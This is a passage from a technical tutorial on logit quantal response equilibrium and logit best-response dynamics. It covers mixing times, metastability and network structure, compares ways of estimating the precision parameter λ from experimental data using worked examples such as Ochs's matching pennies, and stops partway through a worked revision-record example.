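The derivative of F is h + Jm − artanh(m)/λ, which is zero exactly when m = tanh(λ(h + Jm)), so every stationary point of F is a QRE. As I grows, the stationary distribution concentrates on the QRE, or QREs, at which F is highest. Up to a constant, F is the objective V per person when everyone independently uses the same mixed strategy.

In the coordination game at λ = 1, F has only one stationary point, so the frequency of A approaches its QRE value as the population grows. The frequency is 0.693 with two people, 0.776 with ten and 0.802 with a hundred. The correlation between individuals' choices also weakens. The probability that two given people both choose A exceeds the square of the frequency of A by 0.130 in a population of two and by 0.021 in a population of ten.

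Some dependence remains between players' choices across the population. At λ = 1, the share choosing A has a variance of about 0.30/I in a large population, nearly twice the 0.16/I that independent QRE players would produce. A chance rise in the share makes A more attractive to everyone who revises next, so deviations last longer and grow larger. An experimenter who looked only at average frequencies would miss this difference.

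### Many equilibria and one stationary distribution

At λ = 4, F is 0.495 higher at the QRE where almost everyone chooses A than at the one where almost everyone chooses B. With ten people, play near the first is about 400 million times as likely in the long run as play near the second. A population that starts with everyone choosing B may still stay there for a very long time. The QRE at p = 0.024 describes play during that period well, while the stationary distribution describes average play over a time long enough that the starting point doesn't matter.

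For the same reason, a temporary change can have a permanent effect in QRE but not in the stationary distribution. Wolpert and colleagues show that gradually imposing taxes and then removing them can move players to an equilibrium that is better for all of them. Suppose that at λ = 4 both players are in the QRE where they usually choose B. A 25% tax on all payoffs has the same effect as lowering λ to 3, where only the principal branch exists, so repeated responses lead the players to A. They stay at A after the tax ends. In the logit best-response dynamics, the distribution of play eventually returns to the pre-tax stationary distribution.

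When neither action has an advantage (h = 0) and λJ is above 1, the QREs are m = 0 and two nonzero solutions of equal size and opposite sign. The stationary distribution also has a mean of zero, but Blume and Durlauf point out that an evenly divided population is the least likely outcome at large λ. Nearly all the probability is close to the two outer solutions, half near each.

For example, suppose matching on either A or B gives a payoff of 1, and λ = 4. Half the time, about 98% of a large population chooses A, and the other half, about 2% does. Two randomly chosen people therefore match 96% of the time, although each chooses A half the time overall. An equal mixture of the QREs near 98% and 2% reproduces this pattern, but no single QRE does.

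*Propagation of chaos and residual dependence in Gibbs measures on finite sets* (Jalowy, Kabluchko and Löwe, 2024) approximates the joint distribution in this model by an explicit mixture of independent distributions. *Decomposition of mean-field Gibbs distributions into product measures* (2017) covers a wider class of interactions and shows that each part of the mixture is close to a solution of the mean-field equations.

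### Players with only a few neighbours

The stationary distribution and quantal response equilibrium can differ even in a large population if each person interacts with only a few others. *Taming correlations through entropy-efficient measure decompositions with applications to mean-field approximation* (Eldan, 2018) bounds the difference between log Z and its mean-field approximation for networks of two-action players. When everyone interacts equally with everyone else, the bound grows more slowly than the population, so the error per person vanishes. When people are arranged in a circle and interact only with their two nearest neighbours, the bound grows in proportion to the population.

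On a circle, QRE can differ greatly from the stationary distribution. Suppose each person plays a coordination game with both neighbours, earning 1 for each match on either A or B, and λ = 2. The QRE condition has solutions in which 98% of people choose A, or 98% choose B. In the exact stationary distribution for a large circle, about half the people choose A at almost any moment, in blocks that average about eight people. Neighbours match 88% of the time, but the influence of one person's action fades geometrically with distance, so distant blocks are nearly independent. Konno and Ioannides find the same decay of correlation in their exact solution, and warn that the mean-field equation can have three solutions when the circle has only one stationary distribution.

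## How long the dynamics take to reach the stationary distribution

In the coordination game at λ = 1, play comes close to its stationary distribution within a few revisions. It takes much longer at λ = 4, because players who agree on an action rarely make the mistake that would move them to another joint action.

If both players are choosing B, the next player to revise switches to A with probability 1/(1 + exp(4)), so play leaves BB about once in 56 revisions. It leaves AA with probability 1/(1 + exp(8)), or about once in 2,980 revisions. If an experimenter records 20 revisions, a pair that starts at BB stays there throughout with probability 0.70, and a pair that starts at AA does so with probability 0.99. The two records would usually show opposite conventions, although both pairs have the same λ and the same stationary distribution, with AA played 98% of the time and BB 2%.

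When one player switches away from BB, the next revision usually restores agreement, with AA and BB about equally likely. On average, moving from BB to AA takes 112 revisions, and moving back takes about 6,020.

Ignoring this can distort an estimate of λ. The stationary probability of BB is highest at λ = 0.35, where it is 0.261. An analyst who saw only BB and treated the observations as draws from the stationary distribution would therefore estimate λ as 0.35 when its true value was 4.

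When both players revise at once, mismatches persist too. At λ = 4, players who mismatch typically keep swapping actions for about 55 rounds.

### Mixing time

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let Pᵗ(x, y) be the probability that play starting at x is at y after t steps, and let π be the stationary distribution. From the worst starting point, the distance is

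d(t) = max over x of ½ Σ |Pᵗ(x, y) − π(y)|,

where the sum runs over all joint actions y. The mixing time is the smallest t for which d(t) is at most ε, and by convention ε = 1/4. In the coordination game with one-at-a-time revision, BB is the worst starting point.

| λ | Revisions per exit from BB | Revisions per exit from AA | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 56 | 19 |
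| 4 | 56 | 2,980 | 150 |
| 6 | 404 | 162,756 | 1,117 |

A smaller ε gives a longer mixing time. At λ = 4, the distribution of play takes 500 revisions to come within 0.01 of the stationary distribution. If play starts at AA, its distribution is within 0.02 immediately, because the stationary distribution puts nearly all its probability on AA.

Let p and q be the probabilities of leaving AA and BB. Auletta and colleagues show that the mixing time of a two-player coordination game lies between log(1/(2ε))/(p + q) and log(4/ε²)/(p + q). At λ = 4 these bounds are 38 and 227. As λ grows, the mixing time increases in proportion to exp(λh), where h is the payoff a player loses by deviating alone from the equilibrium that is easier to leave. In the running example, that equilibrium is BB and h = 1.

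### Potential barriers

A similar rule holds for potential games with any number of players. Suppose play moves from a joint action x to a joint action y whose potential is at least as high, with one player changing action at a time. The fall this move requires is the furthest the potential drops below its value at x, on the route that keeps this drop smallest. The barrier, ζ, is the largest required fall over all such pairs x and y. In the coordination game ζ = 1, because play can get from BB to AA only through a mismatch, where the potential is 0, compared with 1 at BB. The fall of 2 from AA does not count, since no other joint action has a potential as high.

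Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, prove that if ζ is positive, the mixing time is exp(λζ(1 + o(1))), where o(1) vanishes as λ grows with the game fixed. The lower bound uses a bottleneck argument. If a region R has stationary probability of at most one half, the mixing time is at least 1/(4B(R)), where B(R) is the probability that the next step leaves R when play inside it has its stationary proportions. B(R) is of order exp(−λζ) if every route out of R passes through joint actions whose potential is ζ below the highest potential in R.

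This result gives the growth rate but not a usable number of steps at moderate λ. Auletta and colleagues also have an upper bound that holds at every λ. With n players, at most m actions each, and a difference of D between the highest and lowest potential, the mixing time is at most

2mn exp(λD)(log(1/ε) + λD + n log m).

In the coordination game at λ = 4, this is about 257,000 steps, but the true mixing time is 150 steps. For a small game, it is better to compute the mixing time directly from the transition matrix.

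### Games in which a large λ does not slow convergence

An action is dominant if it is at least as good as every other action whatever the other players do. When every player has a dominant action, Auletta and colleagues bound the mixing time by a constant times mⁿ n log n for every λ. Their proof runs two copies of the process from different starting points, and the same player revises in both copies at each step. A revising player chooses the dominant action in both copies with probability at least 1/m. Once every player has revised, both copies are therefore at the dominant profile with probability at least 1/mⁿ, and they move together after they meet. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* proves a bound of order mⁿ when all players revise simultaneously.

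The dynamics also mix quickly at every λ in the three-player congestion game described earlier, although the game has two Nash equilibria. A revising player chooses the smaller set of facilities with probability at least one half. In any three steps, there is a probability of at least 1/36 that all three players revise and each chooses the smaller set in both copies of the chain. The mixing time is therefore at most 150 steps. Play does not get stuck at the equilibrium with the larger sets, because each player there is indifferent between the two sets.

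A bound that does not depend on λ can still be very large when there are many players. Suppose each player gets 0 if everyone chooses action 0, and −1 otherwise. Action 0 is dominant, but a player gains from choosing it only once all the others have chosen it. Until then, everyone chooses at random. With 20 players and two actions, the mixing time at large λ is more than 262,000 steps. Auletta and colleagues show that with n players and λ clearly below log n, the mixing time of this game is only of order n log n, but the stationary distribution then puts little probability on everyone choosing 0.

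### Metastability

Play that has not reached the stationary distribution may still follow a stable pattern. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, call a distribution μ metastable for T steps if play that starts from μ stays within distance ε of it for that long. The pseudo-mixing time is the number of steps play needs to come within ε of μ from a given starting point.

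In the two-player coordination game, the distribution that puts all its probability on BB changes by q in one step, so it is metastable for at least ε/q steps, which is 298 steps at λ = 8 and ε = 0.1. Auletta and colleagues prove that from every starting point, play reaches some metastable distribution in a number of steps that depends on ε but not on λ, and that this distribution lasts for about ε times the mixing time.

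Their proof needs a correction where it has play from a mismatch getting close to the stationary distribution after a few steps. This is true only if A and B are equally good. In the running example at λ = 4, play from AB takes 73 steps to come within 1/4 of the stationary distribution. The theorem still holds, because an even mixture of AA and BB is also metastable and play from a mismatch reaches it almost immediately.

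In a metastable pattern, players can keep changing their actions while the distribution over joint actions hardly changes. Suppose n players each get 1 if all choose the same action and 0 otherwise. As long as the others disagree among themselves, a revising player is indifferent and picks at random. Auletta and colleagues show that, from any non-unanimous start, the distribution comes close to uniform over all non-unanimous joint actions in about n log n steps and stays close for a number of steps proportional to 2ⁿ.

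For coordination games on larger networks, the results depend on who interacts with whom. Suppose everyone plays with everyone else (a complete network), and payoffs are 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. If λ is at least 8(log n)/n and a large enough majority starts with the same action, play comes close to unanimity on that action within n⁴ steps. On a ring, the metastable distributions are mixtures of "everyone chooses A" and "everyone chooses B". If the actions are equally good, the weight on A is close to the share of players who chose A at the start. Across many groups, the frequency of each convention would then mainly reflect the players' initial choices.

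*Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* extends the theory to potential games in which the potential keeps roughly the same shape as players are added. Every starting point in such a game has a metastable distribution that lasts longer than any polynomial in n. Play reaches it in polynomial time if λ is not too large relative to the inverse of the largest change in potential that one player can cause. The result does not hold for all potential games, since the paper also constructs one without such distributions. The theorems do not imply that a pattern that looks steady in data is metastable, and they provide no test for metastability.

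### When convergence is fast

The economist Glenn Ellison argued in 1993 that a long-run prediction is relevant only if play reaches it in a reasonable time. He found that convergence is very slow on a complete network, where every player interacts with every other, and very fast on a circle where players interact only with those nearby. His players made mistakes at a fixed rate, but the logit rule produces the same difference in speed.

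Suppose everyone starts at B in the running coordination game at λ = 4, with each person's payoff averaged over the people they interact with. In a complete network of ten people, it takes an average of about 46 revisions per person before everyone is choosing A. With a hundred people, it takes about 80,000. On a large circle where each person has two neighbours, about half the people have switched after roughly ten revisions each, however large the circle is. A person whose neighbours both choose B chooses A in only 1.8% of revisions, but one A neighbour raises this to 88%, so a small block of A players spreads quickly.

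Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, explain which networks behave like the circle. Their measure starts from a network's cutwidth. As players switch from B to A one at a time, the number of links between those who have switched and those who have not changes. The cutwidth is the smallest peak this number can have across all switching orders. They subtract a term for the advantage of the risk-dominant action and use the value for the slowest part of the network. At large λ, the time until everyone chooses the risk-dominant action grows exponentially in λ times this value.

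That number stays bounded as players are added if they are located in a space of fixed dimension and link only to others within a fixed distance. In random networks where everyone has k links, it grows in proportion to the number of players, unless the risk-dominant action has a large enough advantage. A large, densely connected group with few links to the rest of the network slows convergence, and the number of links per player does not determine the speed.

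These results concern the time to reach one joint action, and they require a risk-dominant action. Auletta and colleagues bound the mixing time on a ring where A and B are equally good. If matching a neighbour gives a payoff of 1, the mixing time is at most of order exp(2λ) n log n. For 20 players at λ = 2, their argument gives at most 2,440 revisions, or 122 per player. If each player is instead connected to all 19 others and sums the payoffs from those matches, the barrier ζ is 100 and exp(λζ) is exp(200).

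Enough noise also makes convergence fast, even in a complete network. Auletta and colleagues prove that the mixing time of a potential game is of order n log n if λ is below 1/(nδ), where δ is the largest change in potential that one player can cause. This condition is much stricter than necessary. For a hundred people playing the running example with averaged payoffs, it requires λ below 0.005. In a large population, the average follows the differential equation given earlier, and it does not stay near B as long as the game has only one QRE, which is true up to λ = 3.113. At λ = 3, a population that starts at B reaches an even split after about 16 revisions per person, whatever its size.

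### Checking whether play has settled

An analyst can compare the frequencies of joint actions in the two halves of a record. If they differ by more than chance would explain, play had probably not reached the stationary distribution. The comparison has to account for how slowly play changes. In the coordination game at λ = 4, for example, 1,000 revisions give about as much information about the long-run frequency of AA as five independent observations would.

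Starting different groups at different joint actions is a better check. At λ = 4, the frequencies for pairs that start at AA and pairs that start at BB will still differ after 20 revisions but will be almost the same after 500. If all the groups start at BB, their frequencies may match only because none has had time to leave BB.

The fitted λ also implies how long play should stay at one profile. An analyst who saw play stay at BB for 20 revisions and estimated λ as 0.35 would expect play to leave BB about once every 2.4 revisions. The probability of staying there for all 20 would be about 2 in 100,000, so the estimate is inconsistent with the data used to fit it. The analyst could then estimate λ from the individual revisions, which does not require play to have reached the stationary distribution.

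None of these checks can detect a region that no group has visited. In the game where 20 players get 1 only if they are unanimous, with λ = 20, players are unanimous 99.9% of the time in the stationary distribution. But groups that start from a split will choose at random for roughly half a million revisions. During that time, the two halves of each record will match, groups that started from different splits will agree, and the lengths of stays will be exactly those expected at λ = 0. Only a group that started out unanimous would behave differently.

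## Fitting λ to quantal response equilibrium

Logit QRE predicts how often each player chooses each action, so an analyst can estimate λ from each player's action counts alone. The estimate does not depend on the order of play. It also does not depend on which actions occurred together, because players in a QRE randomise independently.

Let nᵢ(a) be the number of times player i chose action a. The log-likelihood of a profile π is

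ℓ(π) = Σ nᵢ(a) log πᵢ(a),

where the sum runs over all players and all their actions. If π could be any profile, the observed frequencies themselves would maximise ℓ. The model allows only some profiles, and researchers apply this restriction in two ways. In the equilibrium correspondence approach, which McKelvey and Palfrey used in their original paper, π must be an exact logit QRE. In the empirical payoff approach, players respond by the logit rule to payoffs that the analyst computes from the observed frequencies. Bland and Turocy trace this second approach to work on auctions by the economists Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu in 2005.

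### The equilibrium correspondence approach

Suppose two people play the coordination game 100 times, and player 1 chooses A 85 times and player 2 chooses it 75 times. In every QRE of this game, both players choose A with the same probability p. The log-likelihood is therefore 160 log p + 40 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.8. The value of λ that makes 0.8 a QRE is

λ = log(0.8/0.2) / (3 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.990.

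Most games have no such formula, so a program follows a branch of QREs by the predictor-corrector method and looks for local maxima of the log-likelihood. McKelvey and Palfrey originally searched over a grid of λ values. Bland and Turocy recommend following the branch because the method already computes how each probability changes along it, so finding a maximum takes almost no extra computation.

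The advantage of this approach is that the fitted behaviour is always an equilibrium of the game, but the program must solve for equilibria.

### The empirical payoff approach

Let fᵢ(a) be the observed frequency of action a, and let vᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a, f) be its expected payoff against the observed frequencies of the other players. The analyst computes these payoffs once, holds them fixed, and chooses the λ that maximises ℓ(π) when

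πᵢ(a) = exp(λvᵢ(a)) / Σ exp(λvᵢ(b)).

In the example, player 2 chose A 75% of the time, so A's advantage for player 1 is 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25. Player 1 chose A 85% of the time, so A's advantage for player 2 is 3 × 0.85 − 1 = 1.55. The estimate is λ = 0.960, close to the 0.990 of the first approach, but the fitted probabilities of A are 0.769 for player 1 and 0.816 for player 2. Player 1 chose A more often than player 2, but the fitted probabilities are in the opposite order because player 1 had the weaker incentive to choose A.

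The case for this approach rests on the equilibrium assumption. Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) explain that if the model is correct, the data can be used to estimate both how people play and what they believe about others, because beliefs in a QRE match behaviour. The analyst can then fit each player separately. Camerer and his co-authors estimated a different λ for each of 46 bidders in an auction experiment, using 11 bids per person. Under the equilibrium correspondence approach, each bidder's behaviour would depend on all 46 parameters.

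### What the empirical payoff estimate matches

With payoffs held fixed, the derivative of log πᵢ(a) with respect to λ is vᵢ(a) minus player i's average payoff under π. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero therefore gives

Σ πᵢ(a)vᵢ(a) = Σ fᵢ(a)vᵢ(a)

when each player made the same number of choices. The fitted probabilities must earn the same total payoff as the observed choices, as in the one-player case, but the total now covers all players. In the example, each player's observed choices earn 1.31 per play on average. The fitted probabilities earn 1.21 for player 1 and 1.41 for player 2, which gives the same total of 2.62.

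The fitted total rises steadily with λ, so only one λ can match the observed total. If the observed choices earn no more than uniform random choice would earn against the same opponents, the estimate is zero.

Bland and Turocy also prove that when the empirical payoff estimate of λ is nonzero, the fitted profile has the highest entropy of all profiles that would earn at least the observed total at the fixed payoffs. The observed frequencies are one of those profiles, so the fit never has lower entropy than the data. A fit based on the equilibrium correspondence can have lower entropy than the data.

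If the observed frequencies are exactly a QRE, both approaches select them and give the same λ. The first does so because the observed frequencies maximise the log-likelihood among all profiles, and the second because they are logit responses to the payoffs they generate. In the coordination game, this happens if both players choose A 80% of the time. When the data come from a QRE, the frequencies converge to that QRE as the sample grows, and both estimates normally converge to the true λ.

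Choice frequencies in finite samples are rarely exact equilibria. For coordination games like the running example, Bland and Turocy prove that if both players choose A more than half the time but at different rates, the empirical payoff estimate of λ is always lower than the equilibrium correspondence estimate. The gap can be large. If player 1 always chooses A and player 2 chooses it half the time, the equilibrium correspondence estimate is 0.88 and the empirical payoff estimate is 0.24. The empirical payoff estimate is lower because player 2 chooses A only half the time despite having the larger incentive to choose it, a payoff advantage of 2.

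The difference is reversed in some games. Suppose A's advantage is 4 when the other player chooses B and 2 when the other player chooses A. The same frequencies then give a λ estimate of 0.44 under the equilibrium correspondence approach and 0.54 under the empirical payoff approach.

The two approaches may give different estimates of λ even when they could fit the same behaviour. Bland and Turocy show this with a game from an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, for which the estimates are 1.229 and 1.074. The probabilities fitted by the empirical payoff approach happen to be a QRE of the game, but at a λ of about 0.63. Payoff differences would be larger under the fitted behaviour than they were under the observed behaviour, so a smaller λ is enough to produce the fitted probabilities. Estimates of λ from the two approaches are therefore not directly comparable.

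### Ochs's matching pennies

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted logit QRE to Ochs's asymmetric matching pennies game. In its Nash equilibrium, Row plays U with probability 1/2 and Column plays L with probability 1/5. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs to 1982 US cents, multiplying Row's by 0.2785 and Column's by 1.1141. The multipliers differ because the experiment used different exchange rates for the two roles (Turocy 2016, *Doing statistical game theory*). The estimates of λ are therefore per 1982 US cent.

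Bland and Turocy repeated the analysis for each block of periods and added the empirical payoff estimates.

| Periods | Observed U, L | λ, equilibrium correspondence | λ, empirical payoff | Fitted U, L, equilibrium correspondence | Fitted U, L, empirical payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 1.856 | 1.007 | 0.615, 0.383 | 0.557, 0.485 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 1.568 | 1.518 | 0.610, 0.405 | 0.601, 0.439 |
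| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 3.306 | 3.344 | 0.614, 0.301 | 0.617, 0.383 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | ∞ | 0 | 0.500, 0.200 | 0.500, 0.500 |

The first λ, 1.856, is probably a misprint for 1.846, which Turocy obtained from the same data. The fitted probabilities determine λ, so they can be used to check it. When U has probability 0.6156, Column's expected payoff is 0.2577 cents higher from R than from L. Column's fitted log-odds of R over L are 0.4756, and dividing this by 0.2577 gives 1.846. Such errors can go uncorrected for years. McKelvey and Palfrey's *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (2015) corrected a fitted λ and a set of fitted probabilities published in 1998, although the likelihoods had been right.

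In the two middle blocks, observed play was close to a QRE and the estimates of λ nearly agree. In the first block, Row chose U only slightly more than half the time, so R paid Column just 0.060 cents more than L. Column still chose R 63% of the time. At the observed payoffs, Column's choices alone would imply a λ of about 9, while Row's would imply about 0.5. The common estimate is close to Row's value because Row had more at stake. In the equilibrium correspondence approach, Column instead responds to a Row who chooses U 61.5% of the time, which gives Column a stronger reason to choose R.

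In the last block, fitting λ to empirical payoffs estimates random choice, while the other approach estimates perfect best responses. Row chose U 45.5% of the time and Column chose L 28.5% of the time, although each action paid more than its alternative against the other role's observed play. The two roles' total payoff was lower than uniform random choice would have earned. With fixed payoffs, any positive λ predicts that players choose the better action more often, so the estimate from empirical payoffs is zero.

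The same frequencies are nevertheless close to the Nash equilibrium. A sample of 100 plays with these frequencies would be about 1,800 times as likely under the Nash mixtures as under uniform play. Near a mixed equilibrium, a player's actions have almost equal payoffs, so a small change in the other player's frequencies can reverse which action has the higher payoff. The empirical payoff estimate depends on whether players favoured the actions that happened to have higher payoffs in the sample, while the equilibrium correspondence estimate depends on how well equilibrium frequencies fit the data.

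In this game, the observed choices gain over random choice by

0.836 × (frequency of U − 0.5) × (frequency of R)

cents per play in total. The empirical payoff estimate is therefore zero whenever Row chooses U no more than half the time. If both players used their Nash mixtures exactly, this would happen in at least half of all samples, however large. Bland and Turocy make the same point more generally: such reversals remain common even when play is arbitrarily close to the mixed equilibrium.

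An infinite estimate of λ means only that the limiting Nash equilibrium fits better than any QRE at finite λ. Players in the last block were clearly not choosing best responses to the observed frequencies.

### Simulations with a known λ

Real data cannot show which estimate is closer to the true λ, which is unknown. Turocy simulated 100 samples of 50 plays from the QRE of Ochs's game at λ = 1.5. The median estimate was 1.46 under the equilibrium correspondence approach and 1.26 under the empirical payoff approach, and the empirical payoff estimate was the lower of the two in 86 samples. Both estimates ranged from zero to more than 5.

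Bland and Turocy ran a larger comparison using an auction from an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey. Two bidders compete for one item. Each knows only their own value for it, which is equally likely to be any of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11 in the low-value treatment, or any of 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12 in the high-value treatment. Each bids a whole number from 0 to 6, but no more than their value. The higher bidder wins and earns their value minus their bid, and a coin toss breaks ties. For each treatment and each true λ, Bland and Turocy drew 200 samples, with 40 bids for each value. The table shows the median estimates.

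| True λ | Low values: equilibrium correspondence | Low values: empirical payoff | High values: equilibrium correspondence | High values: empirical payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.94 | 2.01 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 3.97 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.84 |
| 8 | 8.10 | 7.39 | 7.95 | 7.49 |
| 16 | 16.10 | 12.90 | 16.20 | 15.02 |

The equilibrium correspondence estimates are about equally likely to be above or below the true λ. The empirical payoff estimates are usually too low, and the gap tends to grow with λ. At λ = 16 with low values, the empirical payoff estimate is below the equilibrium correspondence estimate in 99.5% of samples. The fitted bidding is also more random than the bidding that generated the data, so the low λ does not merely reflect a different payoff scale.

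The size of the error depends on the treatment. If bidders have λ = 16 in both treatments, an experimenter who uses empirical payoffs would typically estimate 12.9 with low values and 15.0 with high values, and might wrongly conclude that people choose less precisely when the item is worth less. The equilibrium correspondence approach gives median estimates of 16.1 and 16.2, which makes this mistake much less likely.

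Many researchers care less about λ than about other parameters estimated alongside it. Bland and Turocy added a "joy of winning", an extra payoff of 1 for the winner, and estimated it together with λ. At λ = 16 with low values, the median estimate of this extra payoff was 0.957 under the empirical payoff approach and 1.001 under the equilibrium correspondence approach. With high values, both medians were within 0.005 of 1. The error in the extra parameter is small here but again differs between treatments. In a smaller simulation of a matching pennies game with risk-averse players, Turocy found almost no difference between the approaches. The true risk-aversion parameter was 0.44, and the median estimates were 0.520 and 0.525.

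### Local maxima and infinite estimates

The log-likelihood is concave in the logarithms of the choice probabilities, but the QREs form curves, and the fit along a curve can worsen and then improve as λ rises. Take Ochs's game with its original payoffs, and suppose Row chooses U half the time and Column chooses L 30% of the time. Uniform play at λ = 0 matches Row perfectly but Column badly. As λ rises, the predicted frequency of U moves away from one half before the predicted frequency of L has fallen much, so the fit gets worse. It improves again as both frequencies approach the Nash equilibrium, where the likelihood is highest. With 100 plays, the data are about 220 times as likely there as at λ = 0. A program that started at λ = 0 and stopped when the likelihood fell would therefore report λ = 0 and miss the better fit near the Nash equilibrium.

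In the coordination game, the estimate can jump even more sharply. If players choose A between a third and half of the time, the best-fitting QRE is either uniform play at λ = 0 or the mixed Nash equilibrium at infinite λ. With 200 choices from 100 plays, the estimate is infinite if 83 choices are A and zero if 84 are. The two explanations have almost the same likelihood in both cases, so an analyst should report both peaks and their likelihoods.

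Software does not always make clear that an estimate is infinite. For the last block of Ochs's data, Turocy's program returned a λ of about one million, which is just where it stopped following the curve. Averages of simulated estimates can also be meaningless if a few are infinite, so Bland and Turocy prefer medians.

### Branches other than the principal one

Searching only the principal branch can give a very different estimate of λ. If both players in the coordination game choose B 90% of the time, the best fit on the principal branch is uniform play at λ = 0, because the probability of B never exceeds one half there. On the second branch, these frequencies are an exact QRE at λ = 3.14. With 100 plays, the log-likelihood is −138.6 at λ = 0 and −65.0 at λ = 3.14. The Gambit function that Turocy demonstrated in 2016 searches only the principal branch, so it would return λ = 0.

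The empirical payoff approach gives λ = 3.14 without searching over branches, because the observed frequencies determine which action has the higher payoff, here B. Avoiding the search is an advantage in games with several equilibria, although the other problems remain.

The principal branch is a reasonable place to start because a program can always find it and many games have no other branch. Bland and Turocy add that the best fit will probably lie there if behaviour is noisy enough. But as the coordination game shows, an estimate of zero for λ on this branch may only mean that players settled on the other equilibrium.

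Branches can cross in games with symmetric payoffs, as they do at λ = 2 when matching on either A or B pays 1. A program that follows the branch of uniform play through the crossing will miss the QRE at λ = 2.75 in which both players choose A 90% of the time. Poorly written programs can also get stuck at the crossing. Bland and Turocy note that the direction of the computed tangent reverses there, so a program can detect the crossing and search for the other branches.

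### Large games

Researchers usually defend the empirical payoff approach by saying that equilibria are too hard to compute in large games. Bajari and Hortaçsu, for example, studied auctions with many possible values and bids. Bland and Turocy quote a 2019 auction paper which states that computing the fixed point "is not yet possible using regular computers". In 2016, Turocy put the practical limit at about 100 strategies in total.

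Path-following needs the derivatives of expected payoffs, which take a lot of computation. A game with five players and ten actions each has 100,000 joint actions, and a simple program goes through all of them repeatedly to compute these derivatives.

With two players, however, these derivatives are entries in the payoff table and stay constant along the branch. Bland and Turocy therefore argue that computing time is almost never a good reason to use empirical payoffs in two-player games. The argument extends to two-bidder auctions with private values. They report that their program can compute the QREs of an auction with 50 values and 100 bids per value in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer.

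For larger games, they suggest approximations that keep some of the strategic interaction:

- In some games, such as all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays their bid, most of the derivatives are zero. A program written for the game can skip them.
- The program can update approximate derivatives from payoffs it has already computed. It then has to take shorter steps, but each step costs less, and the corrector step still brings it back to the curve.
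- With more than two players, the analyst can replace the game with a set of two-player games, one for each pair. The payoffs for a pair are averages over the observed play of everyone else.

The last method uses observed frequencies, as the empirical payoff approach does, but each player still responds to the fitted behaviour of the others. Bland and Turocy do not test how accurately it estimates λ. Second-price auctions with related values remain difficult because the payoff from a bid depends on the probabilities of all lower bids.

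Bland used empirical payoffs in a 2019 paper, but in *Application*, a later worked example based on the same experiment, he solves for the equilibrium instead. He warns that using empirical payoffs can fit the data to a very different curve from the actual QREs.

### Finding equilibria by simulation

Path-following requires a starting point on each branch. Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, avoids this requirement by using the fact that a QRE is hard to find but easy to check. For any profile π, a program can compute the logit responses to it and measure the gap. Bland defines a probability density over profiles whose logarithm is

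−w × (sum of squared gaps) + constant,

where w is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The gaps are zero only at a QRE, so the density has equally high peaks at all the QREs and is lower everywhere else. In the coordination game at λ = 4, it has three peaks. At uniform play, the logit response is 0.881 for each player, and the squared gaps add up to 0.29. With w = 100, the density there is exp(−29) times its height at a QRE.

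The program then draws profiles from this density by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the space at random and visits each region in proportion to its probability. A larger w keeps the draws closer to the equilibria but makes it harder for a chain to move between them. Bland therefore runs several chains from different starting points. In a game of chicken with three QREs at λ = 1.5, the chains together found all three.

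To estimate λ, Bland adds the log-likelihood of the data and the log-prior for λ to the log-density. The result of this Bayesian estimation is a distribution of plausible values instead of a single maximum-likelihood estimate, and it depends partly on the prior. Given the data, this distribution can concentrate on any branch that the chains reach.

A chain can also get stuck on the wrong branch. In one simulated dataset for the game of chicken, with 100 choices per role, three of the four chains gave an average λ between 0.41 and 0.45. The fourth started near another branch and gave 3.17. A standard diagnostic detected the mismatch, and the fourth chain's average log-density was −244, compared with about −104 for the others. Bland recommends discarding such a chain, or using a sampler that proposes moves for each chain based on the positions of the others. With that sampler, all the chains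 reached the branch near the data.

Bland still prefers path-following when the analyst needs only the principal branch or can easily reach the others, because it is faster and more precise. Simulation is more useful when a game may have undiscovered branches.

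## Fitting λ to play generated by the dynamics

When players respond to actions they have just seen, the order of play carries information about λ. An analyst with a record of every revision can use the transition likelihood, which is the probability of each recorded choice given what the player saw. If the data contain only joint actions and their order is unknown, the analyst has to use the stationary likelihood, which treats them as draws from the stationary distribution. The transition likelihood is easier to compute and needs fewer assumptions.

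### A record of every revision

Let uₜ(b) be the payoff that the player who makes revision t would get from action b, given the others' current actions, and let aₜ be the action this player chooses. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(λ) = Σ [λuₜ(aₜ) − log Σ exp(λuₜ(b))],

where the outer sum runs over revisions and the inner sum over the player's actions b. The chance that a particular player gets to revise does not depend on λ, so it drops out. Setting the derivative of ℓ to zero gives the same condition as for a single player: the total payoff of the chosen actions must equal the total that the logit rule predicts.

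The second derivative is minus the sum, over revisions, of the variance of uₜ(b) under the logit probabilities. It is negative unless all actions have the same payoff at every revision, so ℓ is concave and has at most one peak. With two actions, the method is an ordinary logit regression of whether the player chose A on A's payoff advantage, and λ is the coefficient. Standard statistical software can fit it if the analyst omits the constant term.

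Here is an invented record of ten revisions in the coordination game, starting from BB. The payoff column gives the chosen action's payoff against the other player's current action.

| Revision | Player | Faces | Chooses | Payoff | Joint action afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | 1 | BB |
| 2 | 2 | B | A | 0 | BA |
| 3 | 1 | A | A | 2 | AA |
| 4 | 2 | A | A | 2 | AA |
| 5 | 1 | A | A | 2 | AA |
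| 6 | 1 | A | B | 0 | BA |
| 7 | 2 | B | B | 1 | BB |
| 8 | 2 | B | B | 1 | BB |
| 9 | 1 | B | A | 0 | AB |
| 10 | 2 | A | A | 2 | AA |

The payoffs add up to 11. Players faced A five times and B five times, so the estimate solves

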